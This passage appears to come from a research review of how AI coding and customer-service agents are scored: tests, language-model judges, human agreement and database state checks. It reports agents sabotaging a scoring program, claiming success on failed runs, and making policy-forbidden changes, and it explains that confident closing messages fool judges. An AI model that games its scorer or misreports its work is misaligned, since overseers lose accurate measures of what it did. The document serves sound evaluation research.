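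The tests also pass code that developers wouldn't accept. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 patches written by AI agents. The maintainers judged that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Their judgments were inconsistent, and they accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score.

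How much of that gap is scoring error depends on what the score is supposed to show. Some patches failed review because of poor style, which the tests never measured, while others didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Only the second group are false passes if the score is supposed to show that the agent resolved the issue, but both groups are if it is supposed to show that the code is ready to merge. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, accordingly first recommends defining the phenomenon to be measured.

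METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. The sample was small enough that the true share of problems with a valid rejected patch could be as high as 19%. This finding and OpenAI's can both be right, because OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject correct code, while METR checked whether the code they had rejected was correct. An agent can write bad code for a problem whose tests are faulty, so OpenAI's 59.4% is not a false-fail rate.

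OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. In a separate review, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so pass incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. This suggests that language models can help audit a scorer, but this review undercounted the faults that produce false passes.

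In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) concludes that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For a benchmark with a judge, it would also need the judge's prompt, the exact model version and the trajectories, because nobody could repeat the scoring without them.

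### How FrontierCode divides the work

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, combines tests with a judge. Its grading criteria are meant to capture whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria of several kinds:

- Ordinary tests check that the code works, and commands check that it builds and follows the project's formatting rules.
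- The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code. If they pass there, they don't detect the bug.
- Limits on which files and how many lines the agent may change catch unnecessary edits. A language model sometimes checks whether the changes stay within the right part of a file.
- A language model marks qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, even if the judge rates its style highly. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

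Cognition also uses a language model to handle tests that are too strict. If an agent chooses a different function name from the one the tests expect, the model edits the tests or the code so that the names match, and the tests then run as usual. This would solve the `get_annotation` problem, but a model that can edit a test could also weaken it.

Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tries to pass it with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it, and four more solutions meant to earn different scores. The first exercise is close to the checklist's item on reward hacking, and people building other judges could copy it with little effort.

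Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though elsewhere they apply the same figure to both false positives and false negatives. They give no separate error rate for the criteria that a language model marks, so it is hard to tell how well that model judges. Cognition doesn't plan to release the tasks, which protects them from leaking into training data but makes the figure hard for outsiders to check. Cognition also ranks its own model on the benchmark. Epoch AI launched a programme of benchmark audits in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and its *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

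Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps most of this method and has 43% more blocking criteria. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's original change, often because reviewers found mistakes in it. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition's own SWE-2 scored 23.9%, down from 50.0% on the previous version, so the new criteria don't appear to favour it.

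The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. If a prompt describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This comes close to what OpenAI counted as a fault in SWE-bench Verified, where tests checked for fixes that nobody had requested. The difference is whether a competent programmer could have worked out the requirement from the code. Reasonable people will disagree about some cases, whether a judge or a test does the scoring.

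### What a judge can do and what needs a state check

A judge can reasonably handle requirements that depend on reading, such as whether code is clear, whether an agent explained its refusal, or whether an unusual solution is as good as the expected one. Rule-based scorers do badly at assessing unusual solutions, which is partly why they under-report the success of web agents. Developers can measure a judge's accuracy and consistency on such questions, although meeting the statistical requirements takes some care.

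Detecting unwanted side effects requires checking the state of the environment. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking both the parts that the task should affect and the parts it shouldn't. A judge that reads only the trajectory may miss that a command deleted an extra file, because the command might print nothing. A judge with tools could look for the file, but it would need evidence that the file had existed.

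A state check is also the better choice when the agent has an incentive to mislead the scorer. Agents can sabotage a scoring program, as the SWE-Lancer case shows, but developers can move the tests out of the agent's reach. A judge has to read at least some of what the agent wrote, and that text could mislead it. WebJudge reduces this risk by leaving out the agent's closing message, but a judge can't decide whether an agent explained a refusal properly without reading the explanation.

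Many tasks need both a program and a judge. In the airline case, a program could look up the booking details that the policy depends on, and a judge would then only have to decide whether the insurance covers the reason the customer gave. The program applies the same rule to every booking, so the airline could run it on live calls without specifying the correct final database for each one. The program would catch the forbidden cancellation, but it would still pass an agent that never replied. The judge would therefore also have to check that the customer got an answer, and the judge's developers would have to test it on empty replies first.

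## How often judges agree with people who reviewed the same runs

The checklist calls for evidence from developers that their judge agrees with people. Most get it by having people label about 100 runs from their own benchmark, and they often report agreement above 90%. Researchers who build datasets to test judges report lower figures. In one study of web agents, about three in ten of the runs the best judge passed had failed. Both sets of figures can be right, because the judges get different amounts of help and the people answer different questions.

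### Developers testing their own judges

Some of the highest agreement figures come from phone tasks. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 130 requests that leave something out, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent has to work out the restaurant from the user's history and ask about the time and the number of guests. Each task has a rubric of about five criteria, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them. On 100 runs, the judge (Claude Sonnet 5) agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of the whole-run verdicts (kappa 0.94).

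This judge's prompt includes information that the agent had to find out, such as the user's profile and, where relevant, the time and party size the user had in mind. To check a booking, the judge mostly compares values on the screen with values in the prompt, as WebArena's judge did with dates. With a rubric like this, a judge would also have caught the forbidden airline cancellation, because the rubric's author would have written that the reservation should still be active.

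Two people each labelled a separate set of 50 runs, so the study doesn't measure how often people would agree with each other. With only 100 runs, three disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate between about 0.6% and 8.5%. Ning and colleagues also rescored all the agents' runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose whole-run verdicts matched the original judge's 96.4% of the time. That is consistent with a rubric that leaves little to interpretation, but the two judges could also be making the same mistakes.

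*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score the quality of each turn in a run, based on whether the agent pursued the right goal, worked efficiently, used the information it had and checked its results. After a practice session, three experts scored 50 turns with the same task-specific rubrics as the judge. The kappa between the judge's scores and the experts' averaged scores was 0.851. It was lowest, at 0.829, for whether the agent had checked its results, because people can reasonably differ about how much checking is enough.

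These figures are good evidence that the judge applies a detailed rubric much as experts do, but they don't show whether it can tell a successful run from a failed one, because the experts didn't label runs for success. The rubric also leaves some room for disagreement between judges. When Wu and colleagues had four models grade the same trajectories, the correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81.

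In *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the judge decides which of two competing values, such as loyalty and fairness, an agent's behaviour favoured. Three psychologists scored 100 runs without knowing which model had produced them or how the judge had scored them. They marked each rubric item 0 (not met), 1 (partly met) or 2 (clearly met), and the judge gave the same mark on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in the judge, whose marks matched 94.8% of the time when it scored the same runs five times.

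In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. The psychologists were told to give the lower mark when the evidence was ambiguous, which may have made them stricter. Even so, the judge's higher marks are a concern for benchmarks that measure success, where full credit for partly finished work produces false passes.

### A strict judge and its effect on the scores

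Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, made a particularly careful comparison. Their agents read images and then act through tools, for example by working out from product photos how many items to order. Three experts labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the majority decided whether each run had succeeded. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the majority on 86% of runs, a kappa of 0.709. The published rates imply these counts:

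| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Experts fail | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

This judge has a false-pass rate of 3.6% and a false-fail rate of 27%, so it is far too strict. Ma and colleagues chose it over two other models partly because it passed the fewest bad runs, and they advise reading their success rates as lower bounds.

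Solving the earlier formula for the true success rate shows how much the judge's strictness matters. The best agent scored 48.8%. If the judge's error rates were the same for that agent as for the sample, its true success rate would be (0.488 − 0.036) / (1 − 0.273 − 0.036), or about 65%. Ma and colleagues conclude that even the strongest model completes fewer than half of the tasks, but that result may be due in large part to the judge's strictness. The correction is rough because it relies on only 44 successful runs, 12 of which the judge wrongly failed. The false-pass rate is also uncertain, and could be as high as 12%, because the sample had only 56 failed runs.

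An 86% agreement rate does not distinguish false passes from false fails. A judge that made 14 false passes and no false fails would have had the same rate, but it would have overstated the agents' success.

### Studies built to test judges

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on five existing benchmarks. Six experts who research web agents reviewed the runs and decided, without a task-specific rubric, whether the agent's actions had achieved the goal. The study then compared 12 judges with the experts. Two were versions of Pan and colleagues' judge, and one came from an earlier project, NNetNav. The other nine used a simple prompt with different models, which saw the final page as either text or a screenshot.

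The study's main measure is precision, the share of the runs a judge passed that experts also considered successful. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed, or 100% minus the false-fail rate. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of runs a scorer passes for each successful run. A perfect scorer would have 100 in the last column of the table.

| Scorer | View of the page | Precision | Recall | Runs passed per 100 true successes |
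|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 110 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 118 |
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Caption | 67.7% | 71.9% | 106 |
| Llama 3.3 | Text | 67.7% | 79.0% | 117 |
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% | 133 |
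| GPT-4o mini | Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 121 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| GPT-4o mini | Text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| NNetNav's judge | Summaries of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |
| The benchmarks' own rules | Varies | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |

No judge reached 70% precision, the share of passed runs that had actually succeeded. The benchmarks' own rule-based scorers were more precise, but they missed 44% of the successes and so gave a success rate only about two-thirds of the true one. All 12 judges passed too many runs, so replacing the rules with any of them would have turned an underestimate into an overestimate. The overestimate would have been small for Pan and colleagues' judge, because its false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out.

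The best judge also varied by benchmark. GPT-4o reading text had the highest precision on WebArena, at 70.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on AssistantBench, which uses live websites, and on VisualWebArena, whose tasks involve images. On WorkArena, a set of basic office-software tasks, Pan and colleagues' judge with captions was right about every run it marked as successful. Precision depended more on the benchmark than on which of the better judges was used. GPT-4o's precision ranged from 63.0% on VisualWebArena to 94.6% on WorkArena, so a team that had validated it only on WorkArena would have greatly overestimated its precision on the other benchmarks.

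Lù and colleagues also asked whether each run contained unnecessary actions that could have side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported such actions, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. This supports using a state check to detect side effects where one is available, although a stronger model might have done better.

These judges are now old, and a later one, Xue and colleagues' WebJudge, agreed with people on about 85% of runs on a different set of web tasks. That figure is hard to compare with a precision of 70%, because agreement also counts the failed runs that a judge correctly rejects.

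*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) is evidence that larger models alone won't eliminate judges' errors. It contains 3,808 workflows in which some tool calls depend on the results of earlier ones. Its six judges ranged from a model with 20 billion parameters to frontier models such as GPT-5.4. On hard queries with no reference answer, each judge was right 77% to 82% of the time, whatever its size. Prompting the judges to reason step by step made almost no difference.

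A program supplied the correct verdicts for that comparison, so the 77% to 82% measures agreement with the program and only indirectly with people. Among judges given the reference answer, QwQ-32B agreed most with the program, but in a separate study with human reviewers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed most with the reviewers. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be cases where a person would have disagreed with the program.

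### One judge, four questions

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the models, tasks and labels all differ. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking the same judge several questions about the same runs. It has 305 tasks on desktop computers, divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether that subgoal was feasible. If it was, they also recorded whether the step advanced the subgoal and whether it completed it. A reviewer independently labelled the same steps, then compared labels with the annotator.

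The table shows macro-F1 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for "yes" answers and another for "no" answers, then averages the two, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

| Question about each step | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
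| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising that a subgoal was complete, which is the question closest to an ordinary pass or fail. It was much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, for instance because a menu didn't contain the required option. People marked 15.3% of subgoals as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. The judge had marked 9.7% as infeasible with no reasoning, and the share fell when it reasoned for longer.

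Raw agreement would have hidden this weakness. A judge that called every subgoal feasible would agree with people about 85% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 46. The score of 61.9 is modestly better than that.

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than completion, since an option that seems missing may be in an unopened menu. People agreed with each other slightly less often on those two questions, but the drop was far smaller than the judge's. Two people working separately still usually reached the same answer, so subjectivity can't be the main explanation for the judge's drop.

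Cost is the main argument for accepting some of these errors. Annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task, while judging the whole set with the strongest model cost about $250, or roughly 80 cents per task. The savings are worth the errors for a team that only needs to know how many subgoals an agent completed.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between the two sets of results comes from what the judge is told. In iPrefBench, eight reviewers refined the tasks and rubrics, and two more people carried out the tasks to check the rubrics, so people had defined success before the judge saw a run. In AgentRewardBench, the judges had to infer what counted as success from the user's request.

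*AgentJudgeBench* varied this help within one study. Rubrics improved agreement by up to 6.5 points, though not for every combination of judge and agent. As tasks got harder, agreement fell 1.5 times faster when judges had no reference answer. But having the reference answer lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, perhaps because they followed it too closely and rejected valid alternatives. More information usually helps a judge, but a gain of 6.5 points wouldn't raise agreement from 80% to 97%.

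The labellers' instructions also affect what agreement shows. Ma and colleagues gave their experts the judge's own prompt, the completion criteria and a record of what had changed in the database. This fairly tests whether the judge applies its instructions correctly, but it can't reveal a fault in them. If the airline benchmark's criteria required only that the agent carry out the customer's request politely, experts and judge would both pass the forbidden cancellation and so agree. The experts in AgentRewardBench weren't restricted to a rubric, so their labels also test whether the judge's standard of success is right. That kind of comparison deserves more weight when the question is whether an agent did its job.

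Judges' figures are lower on harder tasks, partly because agents fail more often on them. GPT-4o's precision fell from 94.6% on WorkArena to 63.0% on WorkArena++, a set of longer tasks on the same software. The longer runs may have been harder to judge, but precision also falls when fewer runs succeed, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, a judge that passes 83% of successful runs and 15% of failed ones has a precision of 89% when 60% of runs succeed and 58% when 20% do.

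Raw agreement is also hard to interpret without the success rate. WebJudge's 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.70 if the judge and people each passed half of the runs, 0.53 if each passed a fifth, and 0.17 if each passed a tenth. Without that rate, we can't tell whether 85% is better or worse than the kappa of 0.709 in MM-ToolSandBox.

When agents fail often, a rubric-based judge can look more accurate than it is. If a run misses one criterion and the judge catches it, a mistake about another criterion doesn't change the verdict. Agents in iPrefBench succeeded on between 26% and 48% of tasks, which means many of the judge's mistakes about individual criteria didn't affect the result. For an agent that meets every criterion, any single mistake turns a pass into a fail. With five criteria and independent errors at a rate of 4.3% on each, the judge would wrongly fail about 20% of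 that agent's runs. The 97% agreement on whole runs may therefore fall as agents improve, even if the judge doesn't get worse.

Developers also select the judge they use, whereas studies of judges include weak ones. Ma and colleagues compared three models and kept the one that agreed best with people. Wang and colleagues tried many designs before settling on one that reads the whole trajectory at once. Agreement measured on the same runs used to choose the judge will be slightly too high. Measuring it on a fresh set of labelled runs would avoid this problem.

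Finally, newer models probably account for part of the difference, since AgentRewardBench tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while iPrefBench used Claude Sonnet 5. Lù and colleagues released their labelled runs, so testing a current judge on them would help show how large that part is.

### When people disagree with each other

Human labels contain mistakes, which limit how much agreement any judge can show. In MM-ToolSandBox, the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.782, not far above the judge's 0.709. In ClawTrack, the figures were 0.874 for people and 0.851 for the judge. However, the paper's main text gives 0.874 for a different group, the experts who wrote the first rubrics, so it is unclear which group the figure describes.

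These comparisons slightly favor the judge. Ma and colleagues compared it with the majority of three experts, and Wu and colleagues with the average of three, whereas the human agreement figures come from comparing individuals with each other. Combining three opinions removes some individual mistakes, so the judge is compared with a more consistent rating. A fairer test would leave out one expert at a time and measure how well that expert and the judge each match the other two.

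Agent-ValueBench shows more clearly how random error in human scores limits a judge's measured agreement with them. The psychologists' combined scores had a reliability of 0.86, where 1 would mean no random error. By the standard formula for combining raters, a single psychologist's scores had a reliability of only about 0.67. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the panel's average. If the panel's remaining errors were random, even a perfect scorer would reach only about √0.86, or 0.93. The judge was therefore close to the highest correlation possible with these scores, and distinguishing it from a better judge would require more raters.

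AgentRewardBench provides less evidence of how often people agree with each other. A second expert labelled only one agent's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. Lù and colleagues give no kappa, and people may have agreed less often on the other benchmarks. Labelling mistakes could account for some of the passes that experts rejected, but probably not most. Experts rejected three in ten of the best judge's passes, whereas that level of disagreement implies that perhaps one label in 20 is wrong.

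People can label the same runs differently even when they have agreed on the criteria. Im's two annotators did, with a kappa of 0.306. When people agree that little, we can't learn much about a judge from its disagreement with either of them.

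## How judges compare with a record of what the agent changed

A database record leaves little doubt about whether an agent cancelled a reservation, whereas people can disagree about whether the agent behaved well. Benchmarks such as τ²-Bench keep this record along with the expected result, so researchers can run a judge and a state check on the same runs. The judges perform poorly in this comparison, although the state check also misses some failures.

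### Four scorers on the same runs

Im ran two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from τ²-Bench. Each agent attempted each task 12 times, which gave 2,160 runs. In three-quarters of them, a second model reviewed the agent's database changes before they went through. Im then scored every run in four ways:

- The benchmark's state check compared the final database and the agent's actions with the expected ones.
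- A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the shortened transcript without the policy or the expected result. Im called it twice per run and counted a split vote as a pass.
- The same judge read the transcript with the full policy in its prompt.
- A simple rule compared two facts, whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. It used no model.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge passed almost everything, and two calls that each passed 95% of runs at random would match about 90% of the time. It agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of runs. The published figures imply these counts:

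| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check passes | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| State check fails | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed. A judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with the state check 53.4% of the time. This judge's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.07.

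These counts don't show which scorer was wrong. To find out, two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any scorer's verdict. They answered three questions about each run: whether the agent had handled the task correctly (which could mean refusing), whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They then met to settle the 80 labels they disagreed on.

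Im weighted the 120 runs to represent all 2,160. On the task question, the state check matched people's judgments 81.8% of the time, the simple rule 76.6%, the judge with the policy 62.2%, and the judge without it 58.4%. On policy compliance, no scorer did better than calling every run compliant, which would have been right 68.8% of the time.

### Eleven forbidden changes

In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, as in the airline cancellation. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im supplied the full transcripts to check whether shortening them had caused this. The judge then passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it.

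Because the airline's cancellation tool doesn't enforce the policy, a forbidden change can look normal in a transcript. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a tool that did enforce it would return an error and change nothing. Differences between tools may partly explain why forbidden changes occurred in 19.3% of unreviewed airline runs but 0.8% of retail ones. Im's simpler explanation is that few of the retail tasks call for a refusal.

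Stronger judges caught more of the forbidden changes but also rejected more good work. The table compares the judges on full transcripts. A fully correct run is one that people approved on all three questions.

| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
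| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| State check | 0 | 9 |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol passed none of the 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. A judge that failed every run would catch all 11 too, so the policy mostly made Sol stricter rather than more accurate. Sol's agreement with people on the task question fell from 73.7% to 58.0%.

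The simple rule's perfect score on forbidden changes means little. Im counted a change as forbidden if people rejected it and the task called for no change, and the rule fails every run in which the agent changed something when the task called for no change. A better test is the 53 runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The state check caught 40 of these, Sol without the policy caught 34, and the rule caught 24. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent was supposed to change something and did, but got the content or timing wrong.

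The model that reviewed changes in advance made the opposite mistake when it rejected a legitimate order change five times in one retail run, mostly because it saw no confirmation that the order was still pending. A tool had returned that status, but it began at character 950 of the result, and the reviewing model received only the first 800 characters. Overall, the reviews didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. Anyone who shortens the input to a model used as a scorer should check what is left out, even though full transcripts barely helped Im's judge.

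### From shares of all runs to error rates

For the default judge, Im's "false pass" and "false fail" figures, which are shares of all runs, are 0.399 and 0.018. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes this kind of figure as a product: the probability that the work is wrong, times the probability that the verifier accepts wrong work. The second factor is the false-pass rate, and dividing by the first recovers it. People judged 56.8% of the weighted runs successful and 43.2% failed, so

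false-pass rate = 0.399 / 0.432 ≈ 92%

false-fail rate = 0.018 / 0.568 ≈ 3%

The judge caught about one in 13 failures. Its false-pass rate is close to the 92.3% obtained by treating the state check as correct on all 2,160 runs. Mistaking 39.9% for the false-pass rate would suggest that the judge caught three in five failures.

The last column of the table shows the gap a scorer would measure between two agents whose true gap is 10 points. Following the earlier formula, it is the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the scorer's two error rates, calculated from unrounded rates.

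| Scorer | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Measured gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, shortened transcript | 92% | 3% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 4.6 |
| Simple rule | 50% | 3% | 4.7 |
| State check | 16% | 20% | 6.4 |

With the default judge, a 10-point lead would almost disappear. Telling apart agents that succeed 50% and 60% of the time would take about 39,000 runs per agent with that judge, about 1,800 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 385 with a perfect scorer. These figures are rough because the error rates come from 120 labelled runs. The default judge's factor, estimated at 0.045, could plausibly be zero, in which case no number of runs would be enough.

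The state check also makes errors. It passed about one in six of the runs that people considered failures and rejected one in five of those they considered successes. It still missed far fewer successes than the rule-based scorers in AgentRewardBench.

### How far Im's result applies

The results for the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, are the study's weakest guide to current practice. It is a small model from April 2025, and few developers would now choose it to judge difficult runs. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are more relevant, but Sol comes from the same company as the other two judges, and Im tested it with essentially one prompt. Sol might have done better with a prompt that asked it to look up each condition in the policy before giving a verdict.

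The human labels have weaknesses too. The two annotators were Im and a colleague who had no part in designing the study. Because they barely agreed on policy compliance, the study can't rank the scorers on that question. The main results on the other two questions held when Im used only the labels that both annotators had independently agreed on.

The simple rule also had an advantage over the judges, because its input included whether each task called for a database change. Im suggests that a company could record this for each type of request. That would work for a request to check a flight time, which should never change the database. For a cancellation request, whether the database should change depends on the booking, so the company would need a program that applies its policy to each case.

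Eleven forbidden changes are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, Sol's 6 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate from 23% to 83%. The sample wasn't random, because Im chose the 120 runs partly by how the scorers had disagreed, and some of the runs could be repeated attempts at the same task. The study is good evidence that a judge can miss most forbidden changes, but it doesn't establish how often a current judge would miss them.

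### Failed runs that end in a claim of success

Judges may do especially badly when a failed agent reports success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs by eight families of models from τ²-Bench's public leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed the state check. Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's closing message. In 616 the agent claimed that the work was done, in 753 it admitted failure, asked whether to proceed or passed the customer to a person, and 361 were unclear. A person who read 200 of the runs agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of them.

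False claims made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In telecom tasks the simulated customer can check the phone independently, which may discourage false claims. Telecom is the only domain where this is possible, so other explanations are hard to rule out.

Five models then judged a sample of the runs. Advani measured how well their scores separated false claims of success from real successes, using AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when the agent's closing message was removed. It did no better, at 0.632, when it saw the whole run and the benchmark's full task specification, including the list of expected actions.

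Advani concludes that the judges had enough information but failed to use it. They tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion, scoring runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. Advani treats every state-check verdict as correct, but the people in Im's study approved nearly a quarter of the runs that the state check failed. A good run that the check wrongly failed would probably end with a confident message, so Advani would count it as a false success and penalise a judge for passing it. The review of 200 runs tested how well the patterns sorted the closing messages, not whether the state check was right.

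The 0.64 also applies only to failures that look like successes. Im cites it as a limit on how well judges identify failed runs of any kind, but the comparison left out the 753 runs that ended honestly. Including them would probably have raised the judges' scores, because judges rated those runs much more suspicious.

Advani also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, which reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If a team could review only 10% of runs, it would find 72% of the false successes by using the classifier to choose which runs to review, compared with 13% using the best judge. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, which had no training examples. The labels also help the classifier, because every false success contains a phrase claiming completion, while some real successes may not. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing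 messages barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. But its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, so a company would need its own labelled failures before relying on such a classifier.

### Correct end states reached the wrong way

A state check gives a careful agent and a lucky one the same score. Suppose the policy allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a flight they say they booked this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct and the run passes, even though the agent would also have cancelled the flight for a customer who was lying.

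In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used a language model to turn the airline's policy into code that looks up the facts each rule depends on. For every database change in a finished run, they checked whether the agent had already made the required lookup or another that returned the same information. If it hadn't, and the run still ended in the expected state, they counted a near miss.

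Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models as agents, with 200 runs each. Depending on the model, near misses made up between 8% and 17% of the runs in which the agent tried to change the database. In these near misses, the agent skipped a check but did not make a forbidden change. Agents most often skipped the flight status lookup. The researchers had added the dedicated tool for this lookup to the benchmark, so the rate on the original benchmark might be different.

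*PolicyGuide* (2026) reports a similar problem but counts individual changes instead of runs, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. In passing runs, an ordinary agent made 25.4% of its airline changes and 47.6% of its retail changes without a lookup that the policy required.

Some passing runs contain actual violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) gave a GPT-5 judge the policy, the expected result and the full transcript of runs by three agents on the original τ-bench. The judge checked for faults such as breaking a rule, misstating the policy, inventing a price or claiming an action the agent never took. It found at least one fault in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had passed, depending on the agent and domain.

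Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. They didn't review the unflagged runs in the same way, so the judge may have missed other violations. The headline percentages also combine serious and minor faults, since a run counts as corrupt whether the agent issued a forbidden refund or misstated a minor rule.

Counting these faults can change which agent looks better. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 passed the state check 68% of the time and Kimi K2 Thinking 61%. When Cao and colleagues counted only runs without a detected fault, Mistral's rate fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%. Customers would probably prefer the agent that doesn't invent prices, so a developer who looks only at the state check could choose the wrong one.

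This also makes GPT-5.6 Sol's strictness harder to interpret. The people in Im's study called a run compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. With the policy in its prompt, Sol may have marked some of the 40 runs as failures because of a skipped check or a misstatement. Those verdicts are errors if the score is meant to cover only the outcome, but some could be correct if it is also meant to cover the agent's conduct.

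Faults in the benchmark can also let an agent pass by accident. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action. If the agent should have refused the action, the run would pass because the database hadn't changed.

### Planted faults that leave the outcome intact

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided doubtful labels by inserting known faults. A script handled 100 refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk. A program then produced 300 versions with one fault each, such as skipping the eligibility check or adding an invented promise to the reply. In 175 of them, the customer still got the right refund or the right referral to a person, so a state check, which inspects only the outcome, would pass them all.

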